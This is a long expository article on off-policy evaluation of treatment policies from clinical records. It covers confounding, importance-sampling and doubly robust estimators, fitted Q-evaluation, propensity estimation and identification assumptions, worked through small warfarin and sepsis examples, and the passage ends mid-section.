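# Off-policy evaluation of treatment policies from clinical records, with bootstrap and adversarial methods

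## Estimating how a treatment policy would do from past patient records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under a new treatment policy, using only the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient with given recorded features, such as age, weight and laboratory results. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a computer's rule for setting the first dose of a blood thinner would keep more patients in the safe range than its doctors do now. Off-policy evaluation can estimate this before any patient receives a dose chosen by the rule. Its statistical methods come from survey statistics, epidemiology and machine learning.

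### What a medical record leaves out

A record holds the patient's features, the treatment and what happened afterwards. As Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, clinicians see the outcome of the option they selected, but nobody sees what the alternatives would have done. In the potential outcomes framework, each patient has an outcome R(a) for every available treatment a, and we observe only the one for the treatment given. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, imagine a patient, Zeus, who would die with a heart transplant and survive without one. Zeus gets the transplant and dies, and the record shows his death but not that he would otherwise have survived. In general, no data can recover the effect of a treatment on one individual, because the effect compares two outcomes and one of them is always missing. This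 does not rule out estimating averages over a population, which is what off-policy evaluation does.

Suppose a patient needs a first dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), and the choices are low, medium and high. Let x be the patient's recorded features, a the dose and r the reward, a number that scores the outcome. For example, r could be 1 if the patient's clotting time settles in the target range and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that clinicians gave patients like this one the low dose 70% of the time, the medium dose 25% and the high dose 5%. Each percentage is a propensity, the probability that clinicians give such a patient a particular treatment. Together the propensities make up the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the records, which some papers call the logging policy. It is written b(a | x), the probability of dose a for a patient with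 features x.

The policy under examination is the target policy, π(a | x). If it gives this patient the low dose with probability 0.2 and the medium dose with probability 0.8, the reward to expect is 0.2 × R(low) + 0.8 × R(medium). When the clinician in fact gave the low dose, the record supplies R(low) and has nothing on R(medium), which carries most of the sum. The policy value is the average of such sums over all patients:

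V(π) = E[ Σ π(a | x) R(a) ]

Here Σ sums over the treatments and E averages over the patient population. The clinicians' own policy needs no such reconstruction because its value, V(b), is the average reward their patients had. All the difficulty in computing V(π) − V(b) therefore comes from estimating V(π).

### Why researchers do not simply try each policy

A randomised trial deals with the missing outcomes by assigning treatments by chance. The groups then differ only by luck, so the results of one group can be used to estimate what the other would have experienced. *Site-specific factors associated with clinical trial recruitment efficiency in general practice settings* (2023) puts the cost of one trial at between US$3.4 million and $21.4 million, depending on its phase and focus. Up to half of trials miss their recruitment target, and only a quarter recruit on time. Costs are also rising,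 and according to *Design and rationale for an empirical investigation of the resource use* (2024), a substantial proportion of the trials that academic investigators start end prematurely.

There are too many candidate policies to test each one in a trial. With three doses and ten groups of patients, there are already 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules that assign one dose to each group, and real records distinguish far more than ten kinds of patient. An algorithm also cannot learn by trial and error on patients. Wu and colleagues call it unethical to deploy such learners directly, since they could make arbitrary choices that harm patients, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes live interaction with intensive-care patients as infeasible. An estimate from records can at least help identify the few policies worth testing in a trial.

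Policy evaluation estimates the value of a fixed policy, whereas policy learning searches many policies for the one with the highest value. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that an analyst must be able to value a fixed policy before optimising one. A fair evaluation needs patient records that the search did not use, because a search over thousands of candidates tends to settle on one whose value is overestimated.

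Both tasks differ from prediction, the more familiar use of machine learning in medicine. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) distinguish asking what will happen from asking what should be done. A model can forecast deaths in intensive care very accurately without identifying which drug would prevent them.

### When sicker patients get the drug

Comparing patients who received a treatment with those who did not can mislead when sicker patients are more likely to be treated. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a population of 20 people, 12 of them in critical condition. Nine of the 12 critical patients received a heart transplant, compared with four of the other eight.

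| Condition before treatment | Deaths with transplant | Deaths without transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Not critical | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Everyone | 7 of 13 (54%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The death rate was the same with or without a heart transplant within each group, at two-thirds for critical patients and a quarter for the others. The bottom row shows a higher death rate with transplants because a larger share of the transplant group was already close to death. To find the death rate if everyone had a transplant, we weight each row's death rate by that row's share of the whole population, which gives 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5. The same calculation for no transplants also gives 0.5. With survival as the reward, "transplant everyone" and "transplant no one" therefore have equal value, although the raw survival rates are 46% with a transplant and 57% without.

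The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In another of the textbook's examples, aspirin halves the risk of death, yet patients who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not, because doctors prescribe it to people at high cardiovascular risk. The same pattern appears in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sickest patients may receive fluids earlier and still have worse outcomes, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues note in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). Confounding remains a concern even with modern methods and large samples. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) investigates whether it explains the positive signal that standard evaluation gave for a policy learned from a stroke registry of 129,000 patients.

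Reweighting could give the right answer in the transplant example only because the records included the patient's condition, the one feature that affected both the choice of treatment and the risk of death. A cause of both treatment and outcome that is missing from the records is called an unmeasured confounder. Clinicians act on many things they see in their patients that are never recorded.

### One decision or many

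Choosing a first dose of an anticoagulant is close to a single decision. The clinician sees the patient, picks a dose, and later learns the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, and every definition above applies to it unchanged.

Sepsis in intensive care is harder because the clinician must decide whether and when to give antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and then keep adjusting them. Researchers commonly divide the stay into steps of, for example, four hours, and treat the dose of fluids and vasopressors at each step as a new decision. The patient's features become a state s that changes from step to step as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and the policy becomes π(a | s). Rewards may come during the stay, such as an improvement in a severity score, or only at the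 end, as survival or death. The policy value is the expected total reward, V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where T is the number of steps. Many studies also apply a fixed discount factor to later rewards.

Evaluating a sequence of treatment decisions is a different problem from evaluating a single one, because each treatment alters the patient's condition at the next step, which affects both the treatments clinicians will then consider and the patient's chances. The number of potential outcomes also grows rapidly with each decision. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of three yes-or-no choices (ventilation, sedation and vasopressors), which make eight combinations. If a clinician made all three choices every four hours for three days, there would be 8¹⁸ possible courses of treatment, about 18 million billion, and each patient's record shows only one.

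As the number of treatment decisions grows, fewer records are useful for evaluating the target policy. Suppose that the policy always names one treatment, and that clinicians chose the same one 80% of the time at each step, independently of their earlier choices. Over 18 steps, only about 1.8% of patients would have received the policy's whole course of treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that, for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size (roughly the number of patients on whom the estimate rests) of only a few dozen. They conclude that patient records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because more of the data can be used to evaluate a policy close to what clinicians already do.

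### Where the methods came from

The weighting idea at the centre of the field is older than its medical uses. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, worked on surveys in which some units are more likely than others to be sampled. Rao (1961), in *Sampling procedures involving unequal probability selection*, gives the example of estimating a total corn harvest. A farm's harvest is closely related to its acreage, so a survey gains precision by drawing large farms more often. To estimate the total without bias, the statistician divides each sampled farm's harvest by that farm's probability of being in the sample and adds up the results, so a farm with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times.

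The same reasoning applies to patients as to farms. The patients who received the medium dose of warfarin are a sample of all patients, chosen by clinicians with unequal probabilities, so a patient who had a one-in-four chance of that dose can stand for four patients. The analogy is imperfect because survey designers set their selection probabilities and know them exactly, while clinicians do not record theirs, so an analyst has to estimate them from the same records.

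Epidemiology contributed methods for evaluating sequences of treatments. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that Robins, a physician by training, worked at an occupational health clinic at Yale and regularly had to testify in workers' compensation cases about whether a chemical exposure had probably caused a worker's illness or death. He found that mainstream biostatistics excluded the question from formal discussion. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, addressed a bias that arises because ill workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the people with the longest exposure are those who stayed healthy enough to work. Leaving work is thus a sign of poor health and also determines later exposure. When earlier exposure also affects who leaves, standard analyses can underestimate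 the harm whether or not they adjust for leaving work. Robins treated the observational study as if it were a randomised trial whose record of assigned treatments had been erased. Applying this method to copper smelter workers, he found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect that the standard methods had missed.

The same structure appears whenever doctors respond to how a patient is doing. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate it with HIV patients who may receive antiretroviral drugs at two times, with a count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus attacks) taken between them. The count reflects the first treatment and influences the second. If an analysis ignores the count, a treatment can look worse because sicker patients received it. Holding the count constant removes part of the first treatment's benefit from the estimate. Each patient has four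 potential outcomes, one for each combination of the two decisions. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin had described potential outcomes for a single treatment. Robins extended them to sequences of treatments, and treated the data as if they came from a trial that randomises the second treatment with probabilities that depend on the first treatment and the CD4 count. Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, later applied inverse-probability weights to treatments that vary over time.

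The term "off-policy evaluation" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) wanted a computer agent to learn about many policies while following only one. They used the terms "behavior policy" and "target policy", and required that the behavior policy have a non-zero chance of taking every action in every state. They started from importance sampling, a classical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. At each step they divided the target policy's probability of the recorded action by the behavior policy's, and they multiplied these ratios along the whole episode to get its weight. If there is a single decision and the target policy always gives one treatment, the ratio reduces to one over the propensity,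 which is the weight used in survey statistics. Precup and colleagues tested their methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems. They had set the behavior policy themselves, so they knew its probabilities, which are not known for clinical records.

### The kinds of evidence

An off-policy estimate depends on assumptions that the records alone cannot confirm. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even an observational study designed to imitate a trial cannot reproduce random assignment. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care, partly because the estimate does not account for whether clinicians follow the advice or how it changes their work.

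Several kinds of evidence help show how far to trust these estimates. Mathematical theory establishes when an estimator converges on the right answer. Semi-synthetic tests combine real patient features with simulated treatment choices, so the true policy value is known. With fully simulated patients, researchers can run the target policy and compare the result with the estimate. Retrospective studies apply the methods to real hospital and registry records, where the true value is unknown. Prospective studies and randomised trials try a policy, or the advice it generates, with clinicians and patients and measure what happens.

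## The estimators: weighting patients, modelling outcomes and combining the two

An analyst can make up for the outcomes that the records lack by fitting a model that predicts them, or by reweighting the patients whose recorded treatment agrees with the target policy so that they also represent everyone else. Doubly robust estimators do both. The choice among these methods is mostly a trade-off between bias, the error that remains on average over repeated samples, and variance, how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

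The table illustrates the trade-off with five invented patients. Each received a first dose of warfarin, and the reward is again 1 for a clotting time in the target range and 0 otherwise. The target policy assigns a single dose to each patient, which matches the recorded dose for everyone except patient 3. The last column gives an outcome model's predictions, also invented, for the policy's dose.

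| Patient | Propensity of the recorded dose | Target policy's probability of that dose | Weight | Reward | Predicted reward under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.9 |

### Predicting the outcomes

The direct method replaces every outcome with a prediction. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) to the records, which predicts the reward of dose a for a patient with features x, and averages its predictions over the policy's choices:

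V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

For the five patients, this estimate is the mean of the last column, 0.70. Its variance is low because every patient counts equally, and the analyst does not need to know how clinicians chose treatments.

The direct method's weakness is its outcome model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically fit this model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate for doses the policy rarely uses and inaccurate for the ones it uses often. Clinicians give patients like patient 5 the policy's dose only 5% of the time, so the model has few examples of it to learn from. The direct method still treats the prediction of 0.9 as if it were as reliable as the others.

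More records do not remove the bias of an outcome model that has the wrong form. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the outcome model omitted an interaction between the treatment and one feature, and the error of the direct method levelled off as the sample grew. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) distrust such estimates because the size of this bias is hard to work out from the data.

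### Weighting the patients

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses no outcome model. It multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight and takes the average:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Among many patients like patient 5, the clinician picks the policy's dose in 5% of cases, and each of those patients contributes 20 × R(a). The other 95% contribute zero. The average contribution is therefore 0.05 × 20 × R(a) = R(a), which is the outcome we want to estimate. The propensity cancels in the same way for every kind of patient, so IPS is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the policy never chooses a dose whose propensity is zero.

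In a single sample, however, the contribution is either 20 or 0. The estimate for the five patients is (1.25 + 0 + 0 + 5 + 20) / 5 = 5.25, which is impossible because the reward cannot exceed 1. Patient 5 accounts for 20 of the 26.25 in the numerator. If that patient's propensity were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the weight would fall to 10 and the estimate to 3.25. Raising patient 1's propensity by the same 0.05, from 0.80 to 0.85, would lower the estimate by about 0.015.

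IPS also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose we score a success as 0 and a failure as −1, which carries the same information. Only patient 2 failed, so IPS now gives −2/5 = −0.4, equivalent to a success rate of 0.6. This differs from the earlier estimate because IPS multiplies any constant added to the rewards by the average weight, which is 5.65 in this sample when it should be 1. The problem is most dangerous when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Under the second scoring, a policy that never matches a recorded dose gets 0, the highest possible estimate.

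### Capping and normalising the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights by putting a floor M under the propensities, so that the weight becomes π / max(M, b). With a floor of 0.2, patient 5's weight drops from 20 to 5 and the estimate drops to 2.25. The floor introduces bias, because a patient with a propensity of 0.05 now contributes, on average, only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of the true outcome. Raising the floor lowers the variance but increases the bias (Wu and colleagues print the opposite, but this direction follows from their own formula). The floor reduces the weights of patients for whom the policy would choose the most unusual treatments, so with positive rewards it tends to understate the value of a policy that departs from normal practice.

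Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V_SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This gives 26.25 / 28.25 = 0.93. A weighted average always stays within the range of the recorded rewards, and both ways of scoring the outcomes now give the same answer. SNIPS is biased in small samples but consistent, meaning it converges on the true value as records accumulate.

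A plausible number is not necessarily a reliable one. Patient 5 holds 71% of the total weight, and if that one patient's clotting time had missed the target range, SNIPS would have been 0.22. The effective sample size measures this dependence:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single patient dominates. Here it is 28.25² / 430.56 = 1.85, so the five patients are equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted ones. It depends only on the weights, so an analyst can check it before looking at any outcomes.

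### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here r̂(xᵢ, π) is the predicted reward under the policy, and the final bracket is the residual, the recorded reward minus the predicted reward for the recorded dose. For the five patients, the weighted residuals are 0.125, −0.8, 0, 1.5 and 2. Their average of 0.565 raises the direct estimate from 0.70 to 1.27.

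That is still impossible, but it is much closer to the possible range than 5.25, because the weight of 20 now multiplies a residual of 0.1 instead of the full reward of 1, as it did in IPS. The improvement depends on a good prediction. If the model had predicted 0.5 for patient 5, the estimate would have been about 2.8. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights, as SNIPS does, gives 0.80.

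| Estimator | Patient 5's propensity is 0.05 | Patient 5's propensity is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| IPS | 5.25 | 3.25 |
| IPS with a floor of 0.2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| SNIPS | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Doubly robust | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Doubly robust, normalised | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effective sample size | 1.85 | 2.55 |

The direct method and the floored estimate do not change because neither uses patient 5's exact propensity, so their stability does not show how accurate they are. The tie in the normalised doubly robust row is a coincidence of the invented predictions.

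The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. If the outcome model is right, the residuals average zero, so even wrong weights add no bias. If the propensities are right, the weighted residuals on average equal the model's error under the target policy and cancel it. More generally, using the definitions of Dudík and colleagues, the bias is the average of Δ × (1 − ϱ) over the target policy's choices, where Δ is the outcome model's error and ϱ is the true propensity divided by the estimated one. For example, if the model overstates the probability of success by 0.10 throughout and ϱ is 0.9, the bias is only 0.01.

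Combining weights with an outcome model protects against bias if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct, but it does little for precision when the weights are bad. In a simulated sequence of 16 decisions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the combined estimator's average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the outcome model was correct and the propensities were wrong. Its root mean squared error, the typical size of a miss, was still 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both models were correct. If both models are wrong, the estimator offers no guarantee.

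Jiang and Li also require the outcome model to be independent of the patients whose residuals correct it. If the model was fitted to those patients' outcomes, their residuals will be too small. Analysts usually split the records, fit the model on one part and compute the correction on the other. Many then swap the parts and average the results, which is known as cross-fitting.

### When decisions come in sequence

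For a course of treatment the weight is the product of ratios that Precup and colleagues used. Write Wᵢₜ for patient i's weight up to step t, and Wᵢ for the weight of the whole course:

Wᵢₜ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)]

The sequential form of IPS, usually called importance sampling, multiplies each patient's total reward by Wᵢ and averages the results. If clinicians give the policy's dose half the time, a patient's weight doubles at each step that matches the policy. After 18 matching steps, which is three days of four-hour decisions, the weight is 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Only one patient in 262,144 would match that far, so a cohort of a few thousand would probably contain none. Importance sampling would then return zero for any such policy, good or bad. With the 80% agreement assumed earlier, the weight after 18 steps is about 56, which is large but sometimes workable.

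The survey shows the same doubling in a log small enough to check by hand. The log has 12 records, each with four decisions about whether to replace an engine, and the behaviour policy picks each option half the time. One record matches the target policy throughout and has a weight of 16. Importance sampling multiplies that record's total reward of 2.22 by 16 and divides by 12, which gives an estimate of 2.97. The true value is 2.05. The variance of the weight is 3 after two decisions and 1,023 after ten.

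Per-decision importance sampling removes some of this variance. A treatment on the third day cannot change a reward that the patient received on the first, so the estimator weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

V_PDIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ Wᵢₜ rᵢₜ

In the engine example this gives 1.84. It helps when rewards arrive during treatment, such as improvements in a severity score. When the only reward is survival at the end, every ratio precedes it, so the two formulas are identical.

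Weighted importance sampling (WIS) is SNIPS for sequences. It divides by the sum of the weights:

V_WIS = Σᵢ Wᵢ (rᵢ₁ + … + rᵢ_T) / Σᵢ Wᵢ

The analyst can also normalise step by step, and Jiang and Li describe that version as the most practical of the importance sampling estimates. WIS keeps the estimate within a sensible range but still needs matching patients. In the engine log it returns 2.22, the total reward of the one matching record. When no record matches, the formula is zero divided by zero, which happened in 21 of the survey's 40 simulated logs with ten decisions.

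Normalising the weights biases the estimate towards the value of the clinicians' own policy. With a single patient, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the policy being evaluated, so the estimate reflects the clinicians' performance. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) shows that the expected value of its weighted estimator shifts from the behaviour policy's value towards the target policy's as records accumulate. When the effective sample size is small, a new policy may therefore look much like existing care.

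### Working backwards with fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is the direct method for sequences. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the target policy makes every later decision. For a stay of T steps it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the last step, and fit a model that predicts the final reward from the patient's state and treatment. Call it Q_T.
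2. Move back one step. For each patient, compute the reward at that step plus what Q_T predicts for the next state under the policy's treatment, and fit a new model to these sums.
3. Repeat until the first step.
4. Average the first model's predictions over the patients' initial states, using the policy's first treatment.

Suppose a patient died after the clinician chose vasopressors at the last step, where the policy would have given fluids. If Q_T predicts a 70% chance of survival with fluids in that state, the previous step's regression uses 0.7 as the patient's outcome instead of the recorded death. FQE thus learns from patients whose treatment departed from the policy, whom WIS discards. FQE also needs no propensities.

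Epidemiologists call the same recursion iterative conditional expectation (ICE) g-computation. Its main weakness, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation*, is that a poor fit late in the stay introduces errors into every earlier step, because each regression learns from the predictions of the one after it. An analyst can fit the whole chain and apply one weighted correction at the end, which works if the outcome models are right after some step and the propensity models are right up to it. A stricter method corrects the target of every regression and needs only one of the two models to be right at each step, but it brings back products of inverse propensities and the instability that FQE had avoided. Chen and colleagues use the step-by-step correction while training their model and the single correction for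 the final estimate.

### Doubly robust estimates for sequences

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences by applying the one-decision formula at each step, starting from the last. In the weighted doubly robust (WDR) version, Thomas and Brunskill replaced the raw weights with normalised ones. With uᵢₜ = Wᵢₜ / Σⱼ Wⱼₜ and uᵢ₀ = 1/n, the estimate is

V_WDR = Σᵢ Σₜ [ uᵢₜ (rᵢₜ − Q(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)) + uᵢ,ₜ₋₁ V(sᵢₜ) ]

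where Q usually comes from FQE and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's treatments. (The formula leaves out discounting.) A good Q makes the weighted terms small, and the estimate then behaves like FQE with a correction.

Even a perfect Q leaves some variance, since patients in the same state respond differently to the same treatment. Jiang and Li derive a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator in problems where the full history matters, and show that the doubly robust estimator reaches it when Q is exactly right. So for long courses of treatment, much of the imprecision comes from the data, and a better formula cannot remove it without further assumptions. If an analyst assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, a single ratio comparing how often patients reach each state under the two policies can replace the product of ratios.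 Some methods find that ratio by minimax optimisation, an adversarial method.

Estimates from the same records can differ considerably. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ventilator policies over as many as 18 four-hour decisions. Removing repeated sentences from clinical notes, and adding the result to the structured data, raised the estimated policy value by 0.27 with FQE, 0.41 with WDR, 0.64 with WIS and 0.75 with simulation in a fitted model of the patients. Weng and colleagues base their conclusion on all four estimates showing an increase. This agreement is a reasonable check on the formulas, but the estimates use the same patients and recorded features, so they would share any error from those sources.

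Some methods combine estimates instead of choosing between them. The MAGIC estimator of Thomas and Brunskill blends WDR with a fitted model of the environment. In *OPERA*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) combine any set of estimates, using resampling to estimate the error of each. They acknowledge that a weighted combination is of little use if every estimate in it is unreliable.

### Estimating what clinicians would have done

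With clinical records, the propensities come from a model that predicts the recorded treatment from the patient's features. This model should be judged on the accuracy of its probabilities, not on how often it predicts the right treatment, because the weights are computed from the probabilities. For the earlier warfarin patient, whose propensities for the low, medium and high dose were 70%, 25% and 5%, one model might estimate exactly those figures and another 96%, 3% and 1%. Both predict the low dose, so they are right equally often, but a patient who received the high dose has a weight of 20 under the first model and 100 under the second.

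The model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that among patients to whom it assigns a 5% probability of some treatment, about 5% receive it. Wu and colleagues note that neural networks of similar accuracy can give widely different probabilities, so they average several networks. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks were often poorly calibrated on sepsis records. A k-nearest-neighbours model, which takes the k most similar patient states on record and counts how many received each treatment, was better calibrated and led to better policy estimates.

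Later studies adopted the method, with adjustments that affect the weights. *POPCORN* (2020) used 100 neighbours and a similarity measure developed with an intensive-care doctor. It set the propensity to 3% when none of the 100 had received the recorded treatment, so such a treatment got a weight of at most 33, while a treatment that one neighbour had received got a propensity of 1% and a weight of up to 100. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) chose nearest neighbours after considering calibration, but then tuned the model on the area under the ROC curve. That score depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would not change if every probability were too extreme.

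Weng and colleagues mixed 5% of a uniform distribution into a neural network's predictions. Their ventilator settings have 196 possible combinations. If the 5% is spread over all of them, the lowest possible probability is about 0.00026, and a single step can still have a weight of nearly 4,000.

Small errors in the estimated propensities also compound. If the estimated propensity of the recorded treatment is 10% too high at each of 18 steps, the final weight is too small by a factor of 5.6. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias from a misestimated behaviour policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and gives an example in which it does.

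Estimated propensities can give better estimates than the true ones. Suppose that clinicians choose between two drugs by tossing a fair coin for each of 100 similar patients, that 60 happen to receive drug A, and that 30 of those recover. With the true propensity of 0.5, each of the 60 has a weight of 2, and IPS estimates the recovery rate for drug A as 30 × 2/100, or 0.6. With the observed frequency of 0.6 as the propensity, each weight is 1.67 and the estimate is 0.5, the actual recovery rate among the patients who took the drug. The estimated propensity corrects for the fact that, by chance, more than half the patients received drug A. SNIPS would also give 0.5 here, but it applies one correction to the whole sample, whereas estimated propensities correct separately for each kind of patient.

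Hirano, Imbens and Ridder showed in 2003 that estimated propensities can improve estimates of average treatment effects. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) extended this result to sequences of decisions in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*. They proved that, in large samples, the variance with estimated propensities is no higher than with the true ones, provided that the family of models they fit includes the true behaviour policy. They had no proof for small samples. In tests ranging from a 4 × 4 grid to simulated robots, estimating the propensities often lowered the error. The gain came from using the same records to estimate the propensities and to evaluate the policy.

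This is in tension with the advice to fit outcome models on separate patients, and it risks overfitting. A model flexible enough to memorise each patient's treatment would give every recorded treatment a propensity close to 1. The weights would then all be close to 1 or 0, and the estimate would be close to the raw average among patients who happened to match the policy, with the confounding left in. Hanna and colleagues suggest using a separate validation set to choose how flexible the propensity model should be, and then fitting it on the records that the evaluation uses.

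## What must be true of the records

The estimators above use records of one policy to estimate the value of another, which works only under certain conditions. When these conditions hold, the records identify the policy value, meaning that an unlimited number of records would determine it exactly. When one fails, the same records can be compatible with several values, and adding patients does not resolve the ambiguity. An analyst can check some conditions against the data but must judge others from knowledge of how the hospital works. Below, Hₜ is everything recorded about a patient before the decision at step t, including earlier treatments. For a single decision, Hₜ is just the features x.

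### The treatment on record

Consistency requires that if a patient received treatment a, the recorded reward r equals the potential outcome R(a). *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) calls this assumption uncontroversial, but hospital records can violate it. As Zhao points out, an entry may show that a treatment was ordered, not that it was given. If a nurse withholds a vasopressor because the patient's blood pressure has recovered, an analyst who reads only the orders will count the patient as a treated survivor. If the hospital logs administered doses, those logs can reveal such cases.

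Consistency is also doubtful when one label covers several treatments. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients' fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, one for no treatment and four for quartiles. The doses had a long tail, so the top level covered a wide range. A policy that recommends the top level does not specify a dose, and its estimated reward is an average over the doses clinicians happened to give in that range.

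R(a) does not exist if the patient dies before it can be measured. A study might score patients by their organ function after 48 hours, but *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) reports that 15% of the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, die and have no such score. Methods for missing data do not apply, because there is no value to fill in. One solution is to use survival as the reward. Park and colleagues instead estimate the policy value among patients who would survive under every treatment. Nobody can tell exactly which patients those are. The method also assumes that treatment never kills a patient who would have lived without it, which is hard to accept when the question is whether aggressive treatment does harm.

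### One patient's treatment and another's outcome

The notation R(a) also assumes that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. Formally, Rᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Rᵢ(aᵢ) for every patient i. Park and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for sepsis, since its severity is unlikely to pass from one patient to another. Shared resources are a more common problem. Zhao notes that giving one person a monitor or an appointment can delay care for someone else. A policy that ventilates more patients might appear to benefit each of them but leave too few nurses for the ward, and the estimate would omit the resulting harm.

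Randomising individuals does not prevent interference between them. A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises each participant's treatment, such as whether a phone sends a reminder. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) notes that this design guarantees overlap and rules out unmeasured confounding, but that interference between participants would still violate consistency. If records include ward occupancy, an analyst can check whether patients fared worse on busy days, but cannot estimate the effect of a level of demand for beds or staff that never occurred.

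### What the clinician knew at the time

The clinician must have had access to everything in Hₜ before choosing treatment aₜ, and the outcome must come afterwards. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, distinguish when an event happened, when its result became available and when someone recorded it. In intensive care these times can be hours apart. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30 and the laboratory reports a high lactate at 9:00. If the database stamps the result with the time of the blood draw, the doctor seems to have acted on a result that nobody had yet seen.

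An analyst can reconstruct what was known if the database keeps all three times, but usually not if it keeps only one. Li and colleagues also suggest giving a model future information to measure how much a leak could improve its apparent performance. Grouping records into blocks of several hours can also leak future information. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that this grouping usually reverses the order of a measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it.

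### No unmeasured confounding

At every decision, the treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes once we account for the recorded history:

R(a₁, …, a_T) ⟂ Aₜ | Hₜ, for every step t and every course of treatment

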